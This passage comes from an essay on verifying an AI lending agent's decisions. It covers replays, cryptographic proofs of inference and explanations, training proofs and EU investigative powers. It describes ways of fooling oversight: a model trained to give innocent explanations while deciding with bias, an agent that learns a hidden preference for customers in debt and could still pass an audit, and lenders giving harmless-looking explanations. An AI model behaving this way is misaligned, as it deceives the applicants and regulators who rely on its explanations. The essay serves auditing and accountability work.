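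If the agent receives a factor such as nationality, the official can change it in every past file and rerun the policy. If no decision changes in 40,000 files, the lender can say that changing the recorded nationality would not have altered any of those decisions. This is a narrower claim than saying that nationality never affects a decision, but it is the one that matters for most complaints.

A mathematical proof can sometimes cover cases that nobody has tested. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for proving that a network gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. The software works through the network layer by layer and calculates upper and lower limits on each unit's output for inputs in that range. If the final limits leave only one possible decision, no input in the range can change it. For the applicant,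 such a proof could let one input vary while the others stayed at her values.

PANDA handled networks with 2.9 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, in about four to six minutes, and checking a proof took 10 to 14 seconds. An earlier system for proving fairness could handle only about 100 parameters. A network the size of Advanzia's is well within PANDA's range. However, each proof covers only inputs close to one applicant's, so a lender with 40,000 applicants would need 40,000 proofs. The method also fails to prove some true claims, because the limits it calculates are wider than the network's actual range of outputs, so a failed proof is not evidence that the lender used the factor.

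Nothing comparable is available for a language model that reads free text, because a name, a school or a turn of phrase can suggest nationality, and nobody can list every such clue. Investigators have to rely on paired files and can report only how often the decision changed in the pairs they tried.

### Proving a decision without revealing the policy

An official who has the policy can run it. The applicant and her lawyer usually can't, because the lender keeps it secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince them that a statement about the policy is true without showing them the policy. In the scheme Kroll and colleagues describe, the lender commits to its policy, the applicant's data and the decision. It then proves that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.

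To make such a proof, the lender's software rewrites the whole computation, including every intermediate result, as equations between whole numbers. The checker then issues random challenges that a false set of equations would almost certainly fail, so it doesn't have to check each equation. With the method Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a claim about a sum of 2^20 terms (about a million) takes 20 short rounds of challenge and response.

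Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce, though the time needed to produce them for language models has fallen steeply. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older estimate assumed a fresh proof for every token, while Sable covers the whole text at once. Solberg puts the improvement at 40 to 64 times per parameter and token. Producing a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text.

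At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per request of that length, proving all 40,000 refusals would cost about $2,560. The lender could instead produce a proof only when somebody disputed a decision, because Sable makes the same prompt and random seed always give the same text. It does this by replacing the model's rounded decimal arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which would also remove one of the main causes of failed replays.

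The lender would have to use the whole-number version for its real decisions, because a proof about that version does not verify the ordinary one's output. The two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model preferred the same next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two newer models, the whole-number version scored at most 1.7 points lower on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for auditors of openly released models.

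Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, while keeping the weights hidden. Solberg reports that it works on a 400-billion-parameter model and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation.

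By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely next one. That could suit a lender whose agent answers only "approve" or "refuse", without random sampling. It suits longer answers less well, because someone could cut "refuse, but offer a smaller loan" to "refuse" and it would still pass as a shorter reply. Solberg's comparison also gives FlashProve's measured input as 1,024 tokens, far too short for a year of bank statements, while Sable proved 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes.

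Lenders that don't need certainty can use faster checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one in which the provider commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals a few that the checker selects. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. A lender that cheated in one place might escape a single check, but probably not hundreds. Xia and colleagues also mention secure hardware that certifies which program ran. This is fast but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

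All these methods establish which computation took place, not whether the logged data were true.

### Proving an explanation

The lender can also prove that it calculated an explanation properly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) provides such proofs for LIME, the local surrogate method. A dishonest lender could run LIME on a different model, or repeat its random sampling until the result looked harmless. *ExpProof* prevents the first by having the lender commit to the model in advance. It prevents the second by making the random sampling depend on one value from the lender and another from the customer, so neither can control it.

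Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two layers of 16 units on three data sets, two of them about credit. Producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The bank proves that its final answer is very close to the best possible one, which takes much less work than proving every step of the search for the best weights.

The proof guarantees that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME describes that model well. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a company from training its model to produce innocent explanations alongside biased decisions. It would be better to prove a counterfactual, because that doesn't rely on an approximation of the policy. The lender would need one proof that its policy refused the real file and another that the same policy approves the altered one.

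### What the agent was trained on

The official can read the reward function that the lender timestamped before training, but the file proves only that the lender had written it, not that anybody used it. For a small agent, she can have the lender repeat the training from the stored code, simulator and seed, and compare the new policy with version 3 on a set of test applicants. The lender's own five runs disagreed on 3% of these applicants, so a similar rate of disagreement would be consistent with the lender's account, but a rate of 20% would need explaining. Even close agreement isn't conclusive, because different reward functions can lead to the same policy.

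A regulator cannot repeat the training of a large language model, so researchers have tried to prove cryptographically that training was done as claimed. Work described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute had only reached logistic regression, a simple statistical model similar to a scorecard. More recent systems cover fine-tuning, in which a company adjusts a small part of a finished model on its own data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds to prove each training step, depending on how much of the model the training could change. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take roughly two to four days. Xia and colleagues report two to four minutes per step for another system, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the training step itself.

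A proof of this kind can show that the lender trained only on the data it declared, provided the proof starts from a known model. It doesn't cover how the supplier trained that model, and that earlier training is most of what shaped a language-model agent. It also doesn't show that the data were genuine, since a lender can commit to falsified loan records as easily as to real ones. The invented lender trained its agent by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and none of the training systems in Xia and colleagues' comparison proves that kind of training.

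*zkLLMPoT* (2026) doesn't use the training history. The developer commits to the finished model, an auditor then chooses test inputs, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. Because the model is already fixed, the developer can't tune it to the test. A proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with a little over 1 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A lender could use a similar method to prove that its agent earns a certain profit on an auditor's simulated applicants. That would be useful, but it would only establish the agent's performance. An agent that learned to prefer customers in debt could also pass if those customers were the profitable ones in the auditor's sample.

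None of these tools can verify the claim about motive. A proof certifies only that certain multiplications took place, and audits for hidden objectives can't yet connect a goal to an individual refusal. Tests that separate profit from customer debt could refute the claim, but passing them would not prove it.

### One applicant with one letter

An applicant on her own can't detect a well-made false explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the lender to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was their shoes. In their proof, a company does this systematically by deciding with a discriminatory rule, finding a harmless rule that would have given the same person the same result, and explaining the harmless rule instead.

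Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of her nationality but writes that it requires a year at the same address. She has lived at hers for 10 months, so she does not meet that requirement, and the stated reason is consistent with the refusal. Such a rule is easy to find. Le Merrer and Trédan show that exactly half of all possible rules that ignore nationality would refuse her.

The decision on a second applicant can show that the lender lied. If the lender approves somebody who has lived at his address for 8 months, it doesn't follow the rule it described. Le Merrer and Trédan look for the clearest form of such a contradiction, a pair of people who are identical in every legitimate respect but receive different decisions. They trained 30 small networks on German credit records and replaced customers' four sensitive characteristics, including age and sex, with those of other customers.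 Replacing all four changed the decision in only 4.25% of cases. They estimate that being 99% sure of finding a contradiction would take 160 pairs if all four characteristics changed together, and 2,555 if only the characteristic combining sex and marital status changed.

No single customer can submit hundreds of applications. A consumer group can collect letters from its members, but real people rarely differ only in nationality, and invented applications may breach the lender's terms or the law. The lender can also block anyone who sends too many requests.

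Pooling letters is much more effective when the letters are precise. The invented lender told the applicant that an income above 2,500 euros would have led to approval if nothing else had changed. If version 3 refused another member of the group who earned 2,550 euros, had one missed payment and had lived at her address for 10 months, the two letters contradict each other. A lender that writes "your profile did not meet our criteria" can't be contradicted in this way, which is another reason for authorities to reject such letters.

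With internal access, the official does not need to find matching people. She can take one real file, change only the nationality, and repeat this for every applicant on record. She still depends on the lender to give her the policy it actually used, so access works best with commitments made before the complaint.

### Investigators' powers

Article 58 of the GDPR gives data-protection authorities most of what they need for a replay. An authority can audit the lender, order it to provide information, and obtain access to all the personal data and other information the authority needs for its tasks. It can also enter the lender's premises and use equipment there, subject to national and EU procedural law, so officials could run version 3 on the lender's own computers without copying anyone's data. Refusing access can lead to a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover,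 whichever is higher.

These powers cover controllers and processors. A supplier that runs its model on applicants' data for the lender is normally a processor, so the authority can approach it directly. A company that sold the lender a finished model and never sees an application is neither a controller nor a processor, so the authority would have to obtain the model through the lender.

The AI Act adds powers over high-risk systems. Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request from an authority must hand over the documents that demonstrate compliance and the automatic logs under its control. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which for banks are normally the financial supervisors, full access to the documentation and the training and testing data sets. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk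 systems, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

Source code alone may reveal little about why a learning agent made a decision. The code may only instruct the agent to choose the action with the highest estimate, while the numbers that produce the estimates are stored in a separate file. Article 74 doesn't specify whether source code includes that file. Annex VII, which covers assessments by outside bodies, expressly mentions trained models and their parameters, so a provider could argue that the legislators deliberately left them out of Article 74. The better reading is probably that Article 74 covers them, because an authority can't assess a learning agent without them. The GDPR sets no special conditions for access to code or parameters, only that the authority needs the information for its tasks.

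As adopted in 2024, Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain any documentation that exists under the Act if they need it for their work. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether somebody suffered discrimination, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have sent their document requests through that authority too.

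The official would rely on the GDPR for the applicant's complaint. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not cover version 3 even in March 2028, because it counts as an older system.

### Do the authorities have the staff?

The GDPR requires member states to give data-protection authorities the human, technical and financial resources they need. Article 70 of the AI Act also requires enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing. Neither law sets a minimum number of staff, so whether an authority can run a replay audit depends on its national budget and on whom it can hire.

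The work is modest if the lender has kept good records. One competent programmer could automate 299 replays of a small agent. Reconstructing all 299 decisions by hand, at two working days each, would take one person nearly three years, so staff should do that only for mismatches and a small random sample. Checking language-model agents requires more statistical skill, and searching a model's internals for hidden goals requires specialists AI companies also want to hire. An authority can bring in an outside expert for a single case, as the Vienna court did for CK.

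Delay may be a bigger problem for regulators than lack of skill. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 for conduct that had ended in 2022. An investigation that slow can succeed with stored files, but the model that made the decisions will often be gone by then.

### Withdrawn models

A lender can keep copies of its own policies and of openly released models, and use the fingerprint to prove that a copy is the right one. Models hosted by a supplier are harder to check later, because suppliers regularly replace old versions and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act expressly requires them to keep a retired model running for somebody else's dispute. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later replay possible in principle, but an official can't use the stored weights until somebody loads them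 onto suitable hardware with the original software and settings.

If the model is gone, the official can still check the logged data, the access records and the training files, but not any claim about whether different data would have changed the decision. The lender would bear the consequences, because it has to show that it complied. An authority should therefore ask the lender and its supplier to preserve the model on the day a complaint arrives, before deciding whether the complaint has merit.
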